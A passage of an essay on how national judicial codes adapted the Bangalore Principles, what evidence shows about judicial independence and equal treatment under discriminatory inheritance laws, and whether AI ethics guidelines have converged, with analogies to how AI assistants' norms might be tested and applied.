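A court can also use the Principles where no local code requires it to. In 2009 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for several British territories, advised the removal of Gibraltar's chief justice. It treated the Principles as guidance on judicial conduct and found the parts on impartiality and propriety especially relevant.

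### Pakistan and Ukraine

Pakistan's code for senior judges dates from the 1960s, so it is not an adaptation of the Principles, but it is a useful comparison because the Supreme Judicial Council, which disciplines those judges, amended it in October 2025, when the Principles were well known. The council passed the amendments by a majority. They tell judges to avoid the media, particularly on questions that could provoke public debate, and to report outside pressure to senior colleagues.

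The amendments followed a letter of March 2024, which soon became public, in which six judges of the Islamabad High Court complained that intelligence agencies were interfering in their work. A judge whose seniors will not act has little protection apart from publicity, though defenders of the amendments can say that judges should settle such matters internally and that courts lose respect when judges quarrel in the newspapers. Belize also restricts public comment by judges, but it tells a judge who learns of improper conduct connected with judicial duties to consider disclosing it publicly, for instance in open court.

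A congress of Ukraine's judges approved a new edition of their Code of Judicial Ethics on 18 September 2024. The Council of Judges unanimously approved a commentary on the code on 2 March 2026, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Council of Judges of Ukraine approves Commentary* (2026). Council members spent much of the discussion on conflicts of interest, unlawful influence and what judges may post on social media. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe supported the drafting.

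| Code | Bangalore values kept | Values added | Values dropped | Main change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belize, 2003 | All six | Accountability | None | Follows the Draft, including its party ban |
| Belize, 2024 | All six | Accountability | None | Wider recusal rule; social media |
| Philippines, 2004 | All six | None | None | More relatives covered; consent rule restored |
| Philippines, 2025 | Five | Fidelity, accountability | Integrity, as a heading | Penalties; social media; AI |
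| Scotland, 2010 | All six | None | None | Guidance only |
| Ireland, 2019 Act | All six | None | None | Values written into statute |
| Uganda, 2003 | All six | None | None | Breach is a disciplinary offence |
| Pakistan, amended 2025 | Not arranged by value | – | – | Limits on contact with the media |
| Ukraine, 2024 | Not arranged by value | – | – | AI |

Most of the countries in the table were included because they used the Principles, so it makes the values look more secure than they may be. Judges' knowledge of the text is also uneven. When an international association of youth and family judges wrote its own principles in 2010, it restated the Bangalore values partly because many judges might not know them.

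### Additions and contradictions

One test of whether a national code adds to the Principles or contradicts them is whether a judge could obey both. In these countries it seems a judge could, provided they follow whichever rule is stricter.

Most of the changes are additions in this sense. Accountability is a clear case, because Belize and the Philippines only wrote out what the Hague judges assumed. The longer lists of relatives make the recusal rule more exact. Belize also kept two requirements from the Draft that go beyond the final text. Its judges may not belong to organisations that practise unjust discrimination, and they must conform to international human rights norms "as far as is feasible" within the limits of domestic law. The Principles only require judges to keep informed about those norms.

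The clearest contradiction is Belize's consent rule. Under rule 2.5 of the Principles, a judge who ought to withdraw may stay only in cases of necessity. Belize also lets the judge stay if the parties agree, which, read literally, includes a judge who is actually biased. A Belizean judge can still comply with both texts by withdrawing, but one who stays because the parties consented follows the national code and breaks the Principles.

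Belize's ban on party membership and Pakistan's ban on media contact forbid things that the Principles allow. They restrict judges' freedom somewhat without making judges less impartial. Critics of Pakistan's amendments would add that silence can make judges less independent.

The same test would work for country-specific versions of an AI assistant. Two versions still share a norm if one assistant could satisfy both, as when one country wants more caution than the other about election questions. They no longer share a norm if each version must present a different side's claim in a border dispute as settled fact.

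### Social media and courts' use of AI

The judges at The Hague wrote the Principles before Facebook existed, and the text has no rule on social media or AI. These subjects therefore show what national judiciaries do when they have no specific rule to copy.

National judiciaries mostly agree that judges may use social media but that their ordinary duties apply there too. Under the 2024 code of the Judiciary of Belize, judges may not discuss pending cases online in ways that could affect the outcome or the fairness of the hearing, even under a false name. The Philippine code warns that bad behaviour online can reduce public confidence in the courts. The agreement is not independent, however, since Belize's wording closely follows guidelines that UNODC's Global Judicial Integrity Network published in 2019.

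The rules on AI are newer and less uniform. The Philippines' 2025 code, as quoted by The Manila Times (2026), lets judges use AI "only for research of relevant legal authorities" and requires them to check the sources before citing them. Ukraine's code permits AI if it does not affect the judge's independence or play a part in weighing evidence and reaching the decision. Belize covers AI in a separate practice direction, which took effect on 12 August 2025. According to the Judiciary of Belize's *Press Release Practice Direction No.18 Ethical Use of AI* (2025), it applies to lawyers and other court users as well as judges. Blenman writes that it recognises AI's potential to help with research, case management "and even drafting", but requires human oversight and disclosure when people use AI in submissions to the court.

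All three judiciaries agree that the judge must make the decision. They needed no new value for this, because they could have derived it from rule 1.1, which requires judges to decide on their own assessment of the facts. They differ on drafting, which matters because judges often discover that an argument fails when they try to write it down, and a judge who only edits a machine's draft may never notice. However, a judge with a thousand waiting cases might reply that delaying judgments is also unjust.

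Judiciaries are also drawing on the same documents for their rules on AI. The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a broader framework for AI in the courts in February 2026, and Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules* reports that the court drew on guidance from UNESCO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

National codes therefore seem to be developing in the same direction on problems that are new to everyone, with a few international bodies supplying much of the wording. They have changed much less on questions that each country's judges had settled before 2001. Belize, for example, kept the Draft's ban on party politics more than twenty years later and lengthened it.

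## Whether adopting a code makes judges more independent

Belize has had two judicial codes based on the Bangalore texts, but a new code does not prove that judges behave differently. Premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that the shared values guide how judges behave, therefore needs evidence about conduct. Most of the research is on independence, the first of the six values, because economists suspect that people invest more where courts can make a government keep its promises.

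### Independence on paper and in practice

The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt created two widely used measures of judicial independence, one de jure (as written in law) and one de facto (as found in practice). *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003) introduced both and tested their effect on growth in 57 countries. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (Voigt, Gutmann and Feld, 2014) updated the measures and covered about twice as many countries. Both measures cover only a country's highest court, since it can overrule the others and is the easiest for a government to pressure.

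The de jure index has twelve parts, including how hard the constitution is to amend, who appoints the judges, whether their terms are renewable and whether a general rule decides which judge gets which case. The de facto index has eight, based on events between 1970 and 2010. A country loses points if, for example, its government removed a judge early, changed the number of judges or failed to carry out the court's rulings. Each part is scored between 0 and 1. For length of service, an average of 12 years scores 0.6, and 20 years or more scores 1. Judges, lawyers, academics and activists supplied the facts by questionnaire, and each index is a simple average of the parts that have data.

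The indices of judicial independence in law and in practice had almost no correlation across 114 countries (−0.01). Only independence in practice was associated with faster economic growth between 1990 and 2008. The estimates imply that a country at the top of that index grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than a similar country at the bottom.

Premise 2 would be hard to defend if written law had no influence on practice, but the figure probably exaggerates the gap between them. Voigt and colleagues call their de facto index "very sticky" because it covers forty years, yet its scores correlate at only 0.35 with those from a decade earlier. They find this correlation reassuring because it is statistically significant, but its low value also suggests a good deal of error in the data, which would hide a real link between law and practice.

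A worse problem is that the index can rate obedient courts as independent. Voigt and colleagues admit that a dictator could appoint family and friends as judges and his country would still score very well, because he would never need to sack them or cut their pay. In their data, autocracies have about the same de facto scores as other countries, which is implausible unless the index rates some obedient courts as independent.

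Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on expert judgment instead. Its *Judicial constraints on the executive index* (2015) measures how far the executive respects the constitution and complies with court rulings, and how far judges can act independently. Experts on each country answer several questions, and a statistical model combines their answers into a score between 0 and 1. Our World in Data's version, *Judicial constraints on the executive index (central estimate)* (2026), covers 1789 to 2025.

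An expert can recognise that a court is obedient even if none of its judges has ever been removed. But a country's general reputation may also influence experts, and one who hears about a new code of conduct may raise the score before any judge behaves differently. The index also leaves out corruption, the problem that the Bangalore project began with. Our World in Data (2026) shows that V-Dem has a separate question about bribes for court decisions, which experts answer on a five-point scale from "always" to "never".

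### Which written rules matter

Hayo and Voigt (2018) ask how far formal legislation is "more than just cheap talk". In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter*, Melton and Ginsburg (2014) found that rules on selecting and removing judges increase independence in practice, but no other written protections do.

They also found that the rules on choosing and removing judges work in combination. This makes sense, because a government bound by only one of these rules can still either appoint its friends or remove judges whose rulings it dislikes. The effect was strongest in authoritarian countries and in places where other institutions could check the executive. One possible reason for the stronger effect in authoritarian countries is that politicians in a competitive democracy expect to lose power some day, and so already have a motive to leave the courts alone.

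This finding offers little support for the Bangalore Principles, because they contain no rules on who can appoint or remove judges. Their language is closer to constitutional declarations that judges are independent, which were among the protections that made no difference.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the Bangalore Principles on how judges behave, and the evidence on ethics codes in other fields is mixed. In 2008 Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of company codes. About a third found that the codes worked, and about a third found no significant effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software developers and students ethical dilemmas, after showing some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The code had no detectable effect on their answers.

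Judges may respond to codes of conduct more than programmers do, because a judge's job is to apply rules and a lawyer who wants a judge to withdraw can quote the code in open court. These are reasons to expect a code to have some effect on judges, but they don't show that it does.

### The eight founding countries

An obvious test would be to measure how much the V-Dem score of each of the eight countries whose chief justices formed the original group changed from 2002, the year of the Hague meeting, to 2025. If the Principles work, one might expect the courts whose leaders helped write them to improve early.

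The subtraction could not show this, however the numbers came out, because too much else happened to these courts in the meantime.

| Country | Events after 2002 that could have moved the score |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | The government separated the magistrates' courts from the executive in 2007. |
| India | In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that gave politicians a say in choosing senior judges. |
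| Nepal | The king took direct power in 2005, and the country abolished the monarchy in 2008. |
| Nigeria | The president suspended the chief justice weeks before the 2019 election. |
| South Africa | The Constitutional Court sentenced a former president to prison for contempt in 2021. |
| Sri Lanka | Parliament impeached the chief justice in 2013, after rulings that had gone against the government. |
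| Tanzania | A 2011 act gave the courts their own administrative service and fund. |
| Uganda | Armed security men surrounded the High Court in 2005 to stop opposition suspects from leaving on bail. |

Uganda best shows the difficulty of judging a code by a country's judicial independence. Breaking its judicial code became a disciplinary offence in 2005, the same year that armed men besieged the High Court. The BTI, an index of political and economic change published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes judicial independence there in 2026 as "eroded", with military courts trying opposition figures. This doesn't show that the code failed, because it governed only the conduct of judges. Much of the V-Dem index likewise measures whether the executive obeys the courts, which a judicial code can hardly affect.

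A rising score would be just as hard to interpret. The UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2023) describes political interference and widespread bribery in Bangladesh's courts. In September 2025, the country's High Court ruled that the Supreme Court should again control and discipline lower-court judges. Constitutional changes had given those powers to the president, according to International IDEA (2025), a democracy organisation. If Bangladesh's score rises as a result, the cause will be a constitutional ruling that did not require a code of conduct.

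There is also no clear "before" and "after". India's senior judges adopted their own statement of judicial values in 1997, five years before the 2002 Principles. Nobody knows how the eight countries would have scored without the Principles. A country's score that fell might have fallen further without them.

Judiciaries adopted their codes in different years, so a better study could compare courts that had just adopted a code with courts that had no new code at the time. Researchers could measure how often judges in each group withdrew from cases, or how long they took to give judgment, before and after the code was adopted. A chief justice who introduces a code is probably making other reforms too, so the effect of the code would still be hard to isolate.

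### The group's own surveys

The judges who met in Vienna in 2000 asked for a survey that would identify specific problems in the courts and track whether later reforms worked. They preferred to question people who had used the courts, because the general public's impressions would not show where things went wrong.

The Public Affairs Centre in Bangalore helped design anonymous questionnaires for judges, lawyers, court staff, litigants and accused people. Research institutes then ran pilot surveys in Uganda, Sri Lanka and the Nigerian states of Lagos and Borno, and reported between September 2002 and January 2003. The Sri Lankan report was titled *A System Under Siege*.

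The Judicial Integrity Group lists eleven main weaknesses for the three countries combined, without percentages. Several are breaches of what became the Bangalore Principles: prejudice, unofficial payments, late judgments, and judges socialising inappropriately with lawyers. Others, such as the high cost of lawyers and some judges' poor English, are problems that no code of conduct could address. Court records also disappeared, which is a matter of ethics if a clerk sold the file to one of the parties, but not if the clerk lost it through carelessness.

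These surveys could have become the best available test of the Principles, because they were conducted just before most countries adopted their codes. Repeating them in 2010 would have shown whether court users reported fewer bribes, but the group's history mentions no second round. Later surveys asked different questions. Afrobarometer's *Uganda* reports declining public trust in the courts and notes that Uganda came 125th of 142 countries in a 2023 index of the rule of law. This is discouraging for a country whose judges have had an enforceable code since 2005, although trust can also fall because newspapers get better at exposing corrupt judges.

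### The 2010 measures and the missing monitor

At the Judicial Integrity Group's 2005 meeting, its coordinator, Nihal Jayawickrama, warned that a national code "might have little or no effect in practice" without some way to enforce it (Judicial Integrity Group, 2005).

The Judicial Integrity Group adopted its *Measures for the Effective Implementation of the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* in Lusaka in January 2010. The first part is for judiciaries, which should adopt a statement of principles, publicise it and teach it to judges. They should also consider setting up two committees. One would advise judges on whether they may do something, such as join the board of a charity. The other would hear complaints, protect the people who make them, and pass serious cases to the body that can discipline the judge. Judges could form a majority of this second committee, but it should preferably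 include enough outsiders to win public confidence.

The most useful measure may be the one on assigning cases. Under it, courts should normally assign cases by an arrangement fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order or random selection, and should not take a case from a judge without a valid reason. This makes it harder for a corrupt court president to send a minister's case to a friendly judge, and outsiders can check the court's records to see whether it followed the arrangement.

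The second part is for states and covers the appointment, tenure, pay, discipline and removal of judges, as well as the judiciary's budget. It therefore includes selection and removal, the two subjects that mattered in Melton and Ginsburg's study. The group recognised that judges alone could not protect the courts from political interference. But the measures are only "guidelines or benchmarks", and the governments most likely to interfere have little reason to follow them.

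In 2012 the group agreed to develop a monitoring mechanism, but apparently it never did. Germany's development ministry offered to pay for a meeting to work on it, but the group's account of its next meeting, in 2020, does not mention monitoring.

The nearest substitute is the review process of the UN Convention against Corruption, which now covers Article 11, the requirement that states strengthen integrity among judges. Governments conduct these reviews by examining one another's laws and practices, but a judiciary's worst problem may be its own government.

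### A standard for criticism and removal

Defenders of the Principles can reply that a rule is useful even when judges break it, because it gives other people a standard for criticising them and, in serious cases, removing them. Kenya's chief justice, Evan Gicheru, made a similar point in 2005, after a committee he had appointed implicated 5 of the 9 judges of the Court of Appeal and 18 of the 36 judges of the High Court in corruption. Sixteen of these 23 retired with their benefits, and a tribunal cleared one. Critics complained that the committee had never let the accused judges answer the allegations. Gicheru thought that an enforceable code with objective principles and procedures would make such cases less unpleasant.

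The best example of the defenders' argument is the removal of Derek Schofield, the chief justice of Gibraltar, who had quarrelled with the government over changes to the courts. Many of the territory's senior lawyers had also complained about him. The constitution allowed the removal of a judge for "inability to discharge the functions of his office", but did not describe how a chief justice should behave. The Privy Council looked to the Bangalore Principles and a 2004 guide for judges in England and Wales for a standard, and in 2009 it advised, by four to three, that he should be removed.

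This case supports the defenders, since judges used the Principles in a decision that ended a colleague's career. But the power to remove him came from the constitution, and the judges could probably have used the English guide instead of the Principles. The Principles also did not settle the matter, since three of the seven members disagreed with the outcome.

Where nobody can enforce the standard, it can only support criticism. In February 2004 the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, wrote to the US chief justice questioning Justice Antonin Scalia's impartiality in a case involving Vice-President Dick Cheney. Scalia had recently gone duck hunting with Cheney. The letter quoted the Principles at length, but Scalia stayed on the case. The Supreme Court had no ethics code of its own until 2023.

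A standard for removal can also help a government that wants to get rid of a judge. In January 2019 Nigerian prosecutors charged the chief justice, Walter Onnoghen, with breaking the constitution's code of conduct for public officers by failing to declare his assets properly. Onnoghen said he had forgotten. President Muhammadu Buhari suspended him a few weeks before an election that the Supreme Court might have had to rule on. A tribunal convicted him that April, and an appeal court acquitted him in 2024. The rule was sensible and he may well have broken it, but the timing suited the president. A code is much safer when it is enforced by a body that the government does not control.

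### Judging AI norms by their text

A developer's norms document is the equivalent of de jure independence, the independence judges have on paper. The document may be admirable, but critics need to look at an assistant's answers to judge whether it is fair. AI systems could follow their norms more closely than judges follow their codes, because developers can use the document in training and then test the result. Finding out how closely they do so in practice requires testing the systems themselves.

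The judges' experience suggests that when a developer rewrites its norms, somebody should test the assistant with the same questions before and after the change. The group's surveys would have made this comparison for courts if anyone had repeated them. The tests also shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof of independence, which is a mistake with courts too. An assistant that no government complains about might be impartial, or it might be telling every government what it wants to hear.

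Users can still quote the text against the company when an answer violates it, and their complaints are more likely to succeed if someone outside the company can act on them. Melton and Ginsburg's results suggest that readers of these documents, who tend to concentrate on the values, should pay at least as much attention to who can change the norms and who can have a model corrected or withdrawn for breaking them.

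## Equal treatment where the law itself discriminates

Equality is the most likely of the six Bangalore values to conflict with a country's law. Almost no national laws require judges to be partial or dishonest, but many distinguish between people by sex or religion, as most older legal traditions did. Even a judge who follows the Principles closely may therefore have to apply a law that gives a daughter a smaller inheritance than her brother.

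### What counts as an irrelevant ground

Five rules apply the value of equality. Rule 5.1 requires judges to understand the diversity of their society. It lists eleven sources of difference, including race, sex, religion, caste, age, marital status, and social and economic status, along with "other like causes", and calls them all "irrelevant grounds". Rule 5.2 forbids judges to show bias on these grounds, and rule 5.3 forbids them to treat the people they deal with, from litigants to court staff, differently because of them. The last two rules make judges responsible for how their staff and the lawyers in court behave.

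The label "irrelevant grounds" is misleading, because nearly everything on the list is sometimes relevant. The law uses age to decide who can draw a pension, marital status to decide who inherits as a widow, and economic status to decide who pays more tax. Rule 5.5 partly allows for this. It requires judges to stop lawyers from showing prejudice on irrelevant grounds, "except such as are legally relevant to an issue in proceedings". Read literally, the exception is contradictory, because it covers irrelevant grounds that are relevant. The drafters presumably meant that a lawyer in a sex discrimination case may talk about sex, as UNODC explains in its Commentary.

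The words "legally relevant" also suggest that relevance depends on the law being applied. The Principles contain no test of relevance, so judges have to find one in that law. If a statute gives a son twice a daughter's share, the judge has to ask which heirs are male before dividing the estate. A Norwegian judge with an identical estate would have no reason to ask, yet both judges could say they had ignored every irrelevant ground.

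### Three changes at The Hague

The Bangalore Draft had three provisions that bear on discriminatory laws and customs, and the Hague judges changed all of them.

| Subject | Bangalore Draft (2001) | Bangalore Principles (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights norms (6.4) | Judges must keep informed of them and, within the limits of national law, "shall conform to such norms as far as is feasible" | Judges must keep informed of them |
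| Discriminatory organisations (5.6) | Judges may not belong to or associate with any organisation "that practises unjust discrimination" on an irrelevant ground | No rule |
| Definition of "judge" | Includes "a magistrate, a member of customary or village courts" and anyone exercising judicial office | "any person exercising judicial power, however designated" |

The change to rule 6.4 matters most. Suppose a judge can defend two interpretations of an inheritance statute, one of which treats women better. The Draft would have required the judge to prefer that one if it was closer to human rights norms, while the Principles require the judge to know about the norms but allow either interpretation.

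The ban on joining discriminatory organisations would have been awkward to apply, because many religious bodies reserve their highest offices for men and somebody would have had to decide whether that was "unjust". Without the ban, anyone complaining about a judge who joins a whites-only club has to rely on more general rules, such as the duty to maintain public confidence in the judge's impartiality.

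The new definition of a judge matters because village elders decide many disputes about marriage and inheritance. An elder whose authority comes only from custom could now argue that he exercises no judicial power.

The records, including the Judicial Integrity Group's list of amendments, do not explain any of these changes. UNODC's history of the drafting describes many objections from civil-law judges, even to the list of permitted hobbies and outside work, but none to these three provisions. The working party of the Consultative Council of European Judges had not asked for the changes either. In the Judicial Integrity Group's copy of the Draft, the footnote to the ban cites nine existing codes in support, including those of Bangladesh, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda.

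The Hague judges were shortening the text and may have cut the ban for that reason. The same amendment deleted two rules, on private investigations and private contact with litigants, that had little to do with equality. The judges may also have worried that a duty to conform to human rights norms would lead courts to do parliament's job. A judge from a country with religious family law may have objected to it, but there is no record of this.

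At the same meeting, the Hague judges made the rules for the courtroom stricter by deleting "unjust" from 5.3. The Draft had prohibited "unjust differentiation" between people, which left room for differentiation that a judge considered just. Whether or not they planned it, the judges ended up asking for more equality inside the courtroom than the Draft had, and less outside it.

### Inheritance and divorce in three countries

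In countries with legal pluralism, several bodies of law exist side by side, and the one that governs a family may depend on its religion or ethnic group. Judges there regularly face rules that treat men and women differently.

South Africa's best-known case is *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha*, which the Constitutional Court decided in 2004. Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, died in 2002 without a will. He had bought land in Cape Town with state housing subsidies and lived there in an informal shelter with Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, and the younger of their two daughters. Under a 1927 act, the estates of Africans who left no will passed by "Black law and custom". Officials took this to mean that only male relatives could inherit, so the magistrate named Mgolombane's father, who lived far away in the Eastern Cape, as the sole heir. The father planned to sell the land to pay for the funeral,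 and Bhe feared that she and her daughters would be homeless.

The court heard this case together with that of Charlotte Shibi, whose unmarried brother had died in 1995. The magistrate in her case began an inquiry into who should inherit, then paused it until a constitutional challenge in another case was decided. When the High Court rejected that challenge, the magistrate put a male cousin in charge of the estate without notifying Shibi again. After relatives complained that he was misusing the money, a lawyer replaced him and gave the remaining 11,468 rand to another male cousin.

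Pius Langa, who had helped write the Bangalore Draft, wrote the majority judgment. The government did not defend the 1927 act, and Langa called it a "cornerstone of racial oppression". He was more sympathetic to the custom. Traditionally, the heir took over the dead man's duty to support the whole family, so he controlled the property for their benefit, but in modern cities heirs often took the property without taking on the duty. Langa also distinguished the "official" customary law of statutes and textbooks from the "living" law that people followed, under which widows often kept their husbands' land.

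*To Develop or Not to Develop the Customary Law* notes that the majority struck down the male-only rule instead of adapting the custom so that women could inherit. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's summary, estates governed by the custom now had to pass under the same act as everyone else's, with special provision for men with several wives. Justice Sandile Ngcobo, who dissented in part, would have kept the custom and opened it to women. His solution respected pluralism more, but Langa's had a practical advantage, because the living law varied from place to place and a widow facing eviction needs to know what the rule is.

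Indian courts apply Muslim law to many family disputes between Muslims. A 1986 act required a Muslim man who divorced his wife to make "a reasonable and fair provision and maintenance" for her within the waiting period that follows, which is about three months. Many people understood this to mean that he owed her nothing afterwards, although divorced women of other religions could claim support for longer. In *Danial Latifi v Union of India* (2001), the Supreme Court interpreted the three months as the deadline by which the husband had to arrange for her whole future. The court upheld the act on this interpretation, and indicated that the harsher one would have made it unconstitutional.

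Egypt's inheritance law follows a verse of the Quran in giving a daughter half a son's share, and courts have often applied it to Christians too. Huda Nasrallah, a Coptic Christian lawyer, asked for the same share of her father's estate as her two brothers, who supported her. Two courts ruled against her before a Cairo court decided in her favour in 2019, relying on her church's rules. Egypt's constitution makes Christians' own principles the main source of law for their personal status, so a Muslim daughter could not have used this argument.

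The judges in these countries had similar options, but with different limits.

| Option | South Africa | India | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | The magistrates did, and male relatives inherited | The husband pays for about three months | Two courts did, so Nasrallah would have received half a brother's share |
| Read it narrowly | Ask which custom the family's community really follows | The Supreme Court did, by treating the three months as a deadline | The Cairo court did, by not applying the Islamic rule to a Christian family |
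| Send it for constitutional review | Two High Courts declared the provisions invalid, and the Constitutional Court had to confirm this | The Supreme Court could have struck down the act itself | A judge may refer a law to the Supreme Constitutional Court, but that court treats explicit Quranic rules as fixed |
| Refuse to apply it | Magistrates had no power to rule on whether a statute was constitutional | A trial judge who ignored the act would have invited an appeal | A trial judge who ignored the rule for a Muslim family would invite an appeal |

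A judge who refuses to apply a discriminatory law seldom helps the person it harms. If the judge withdraws, a colleague will apply the law, and if the judge defies it, a higher court will probably reverse the decision. South African lawyers debated whether judges should resign under apartheid. In 1984 the legal scholar Raymond Wacks said that judges with a conscience should, because they could not do justice within that system. John Dugard, also a legal scholar, replied that they could still do some good by interpreting statutes in favour of liberty. Dugard's position seems stronger where the wording leaves judges a real choice, since without one a decent judge mainly makes an unjust law look more respectable.

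### Does equality reach the law itself?

The fifth value, equality, can be read as governing only how judges treat the people who appear before them, or as also applying to the law they use to decide the case.

Most of the text supports the narrow reading. The value concerns equality "before the courts", and the preamble quotes the matching guarantee in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It does not quote the covenant's article 26, which guarantees "equal protection of the law" and is the usual basis for challenging discriminatory laws. The Principles also "supplement" existing law without overriding it, and rule 1.1 requires judges to decide according to law. The Commentary's examples under equality are nearly all about manners, such as a judge who calls a woman lawyer "sweetie" or insults a prisoner while passing sentence. The head of Egypt's Supreme Constitutional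 Court took part at The Hague, and he probably did not think he was condemning Egypt's inheritance law.

The wider reading also has some support. Rule 5.3 forbids judges to differentiate on irrelevant grounds when they carry out their duties, and deciding a case is one of those duties. UNODC expects judges to know the UN convention on discrimination against women. That treaty requires states to abolish discriminatory laws, which suggests that UNODC is concerned with more than how judges speak to women. Most importantly, the Commentary on rule 6.4 says judges must use their powers in line with international law "to the full extent that domestic law permits". This restores much of the duty that the Hague judges had deleted.

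Under the wider reading, however, a judge needs a way to distinguish a pension age from a half share, because both treat people differently on a listed ground. South Africa's court asked whether the discrimination was unfair, and then whether an open and democratic society could justify it. The Principles have no such test, and a judge who invented one could use it against any law he disliked.

The narrow reading is therefore the better interpretation of the Principles, with the Commentary's addition that judges should choose the more equal result where the law leaves a real choice. This supports the Indian and Egyptian rulings, but it would not help a Muslim daughter in Cairo. Uncomfortably, it also means that the magistrate in Khayelitsha could have listened to Bhe with perfect courtesy, awarded everything to the grandfather and broken none of the equality rules. The magistrate in Shibi's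 case has a weaker defence, because appointing the cousin without telling Shibi was unequal treatment even on the narrow reading.

This also limits what the 2002 agreement can prove. Judges from Egypt and Norway could both accept equality as a value partly because doing so did not require either country to change its inheritance laws.

### A daughter asks what she will inherit

Suppose a Muslim woman in Egypt asks an AI assistant what she will inherit from her father. His parents are dead, he has a wife, one son and one daughter, and he expects to leave 240,000 pounds after debts. His widow receives an eighth, or 30,000. The children divide the other 210,000 two to one, so her brother gets 140,000 and she gets 70,000.

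The narrow reading requires the assistant to give her that figure and to check the facts that could change it, including her religion. The assistant should explain the calculation as fully as it would to her brother, without assuming that she resents the rule or approves of it. An assistant that told her 105,000 because equal shares seem fairer would fail her badly, since she might plan around money she will never get. An accurate figure also protects her if her brother offers less than 70,000, because deliberately withholding an heir's share has been a crime in Egypt since 2017.

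On the wider reading, this answer is correct but incomplete. The assistant should add, without being asked, that her share is smaller because she is a woman and that her family can lawfully change the result. Her father could give her property during his lifetime or, in Egypt, leave her up to a third of his estate by will. Her brother could give her part of his share. The assistant should also tell her that a constitutional challenge would very probably fail. If it discusses whether the rule is fair, it should include the defenders' argument that sons must support their families while daughters may keep what they inherit, and the critics' reply that many sons no longer provide that support. Langa raised a similar point about the South African custom.

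The assistant has an easier job than the judge, because describing a law does not enforce it. The assistant can state the rule exactly and still tell her about lawful ways to avoid its effects, whereas a judge dividing the estate must decide each heir's share. Even a developer that prefers the narrow reading therefore has a strong reason to include these alternatives, although some governments may object to any criticism of religious law.

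The case is harder if the brother asks what he will inherit. On the narrow reading, the assistant need only tell him his own figure, 140,000 pounds, and take the same care over the facts. On the wider reading, it should also tell him that his sister will get half as much and that he is free to share.

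## Whether AI ethics guidelines have converged as judicial codes did

Companies, governments and charities have published hundreds of AI ethics guidelines since 2016, and the same few words appear in most of them. People who believe the world already agrees on how AI should behave usually cite surveys of these documents. This overlap resembles the judges' agreement on the six Bangalore values, but the judges also agreed on some exact rules, such as the one on recusal. It is less clear that AI guidelines share such rules.

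### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) grouped the contents of 84 AI ethics guidelines into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and dignity in only 13. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents, while China and the countries of Africa and South America produced none.

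The next year Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University published a survey of 36 prominent documents, all of which mentioned fairness. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reports that survey's counts and adds a larger survey of 200 documents from 37 countries. The team worked in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so they could include Chinese or Arabic guidelines only in translation.

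The newest of these surveys, *The fragmentation of responsible AI* (Guy, Cox and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. It covers 80 documents that were current in May 2024 and relevant to British professions in settings from hospitals to law firms.

| Survey | Documents | Headings | Transparency | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | 87% | 81% | 56% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | 94% | 100% | 97% |
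| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| Guy and colleagues | 80 | 31 | 76% | 64% | 70% |

The percentages depend partly on how broad the researchers made each heading. In the 2019 survey, "justice and fairness" also covers equality, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision and about a dozen other ideas. A company that tests its data for bias and a trade union that wants AI's profits shared would both count as supporting it. Guy and colleagues stayed closer to the documents' own wording and needed 31 headings. They concluded that there was a "consensus of terms without any real conceptual consensus". When a third researcher recoded 13 of the documents, she or he agreed with the original coding only 73 per cent of the time, so the researchers often disagreed about which principles a document contained.

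Summaries can make the agreement look greater still. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a survey of 54 national and international declarations, reports "universal adoption" of fairness, accountability and privacy in its abstract, but it found privacy in only half of the European declarations. "Universal" seems to mean that all four world regions favoured these principles, not that every declaration included them.

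The guidelines also use the same words for different demands. Under transparency, Jobin and colleagues found calls to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to call for audits, while companies preferred technical solutions. The guidelines differed on whether developers, institutions or the whole industry should be responsible for harm, and some included the option of holding the AI itself accountable. Some demands conflict, since larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias but give people less control over their personal data.

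"Fairness" is the most important word for this comparison. In the 2019 survey it mostly meant avoiding unwanted bias and discrimination, which is closer to equality, the fifth Bangalore value, than to impartiality between two sides of an argument. A developer could follow nearly all of these guidelines and still not know what to tell users about a political dispute such as Kashmir.

National strategies show a similar pattern. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, examined 74 of them and found that 68 supported the ethical use of AI. The strategies differed much more on human rights, public participation, and diversity and inclusion. In Fjeld's earlier sample, 88 per cent of private-sector documents mentioned human rights, compared with 46 per cent of government documents. This may be because companies face few consequences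 for promising to respect human rights, whereas critics can quote a government's promise against it.

### What governments have agreed

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. Forty-two countries initially backed them, and in June 2019 the G20, which includes China, drew on them for its own AI principles.

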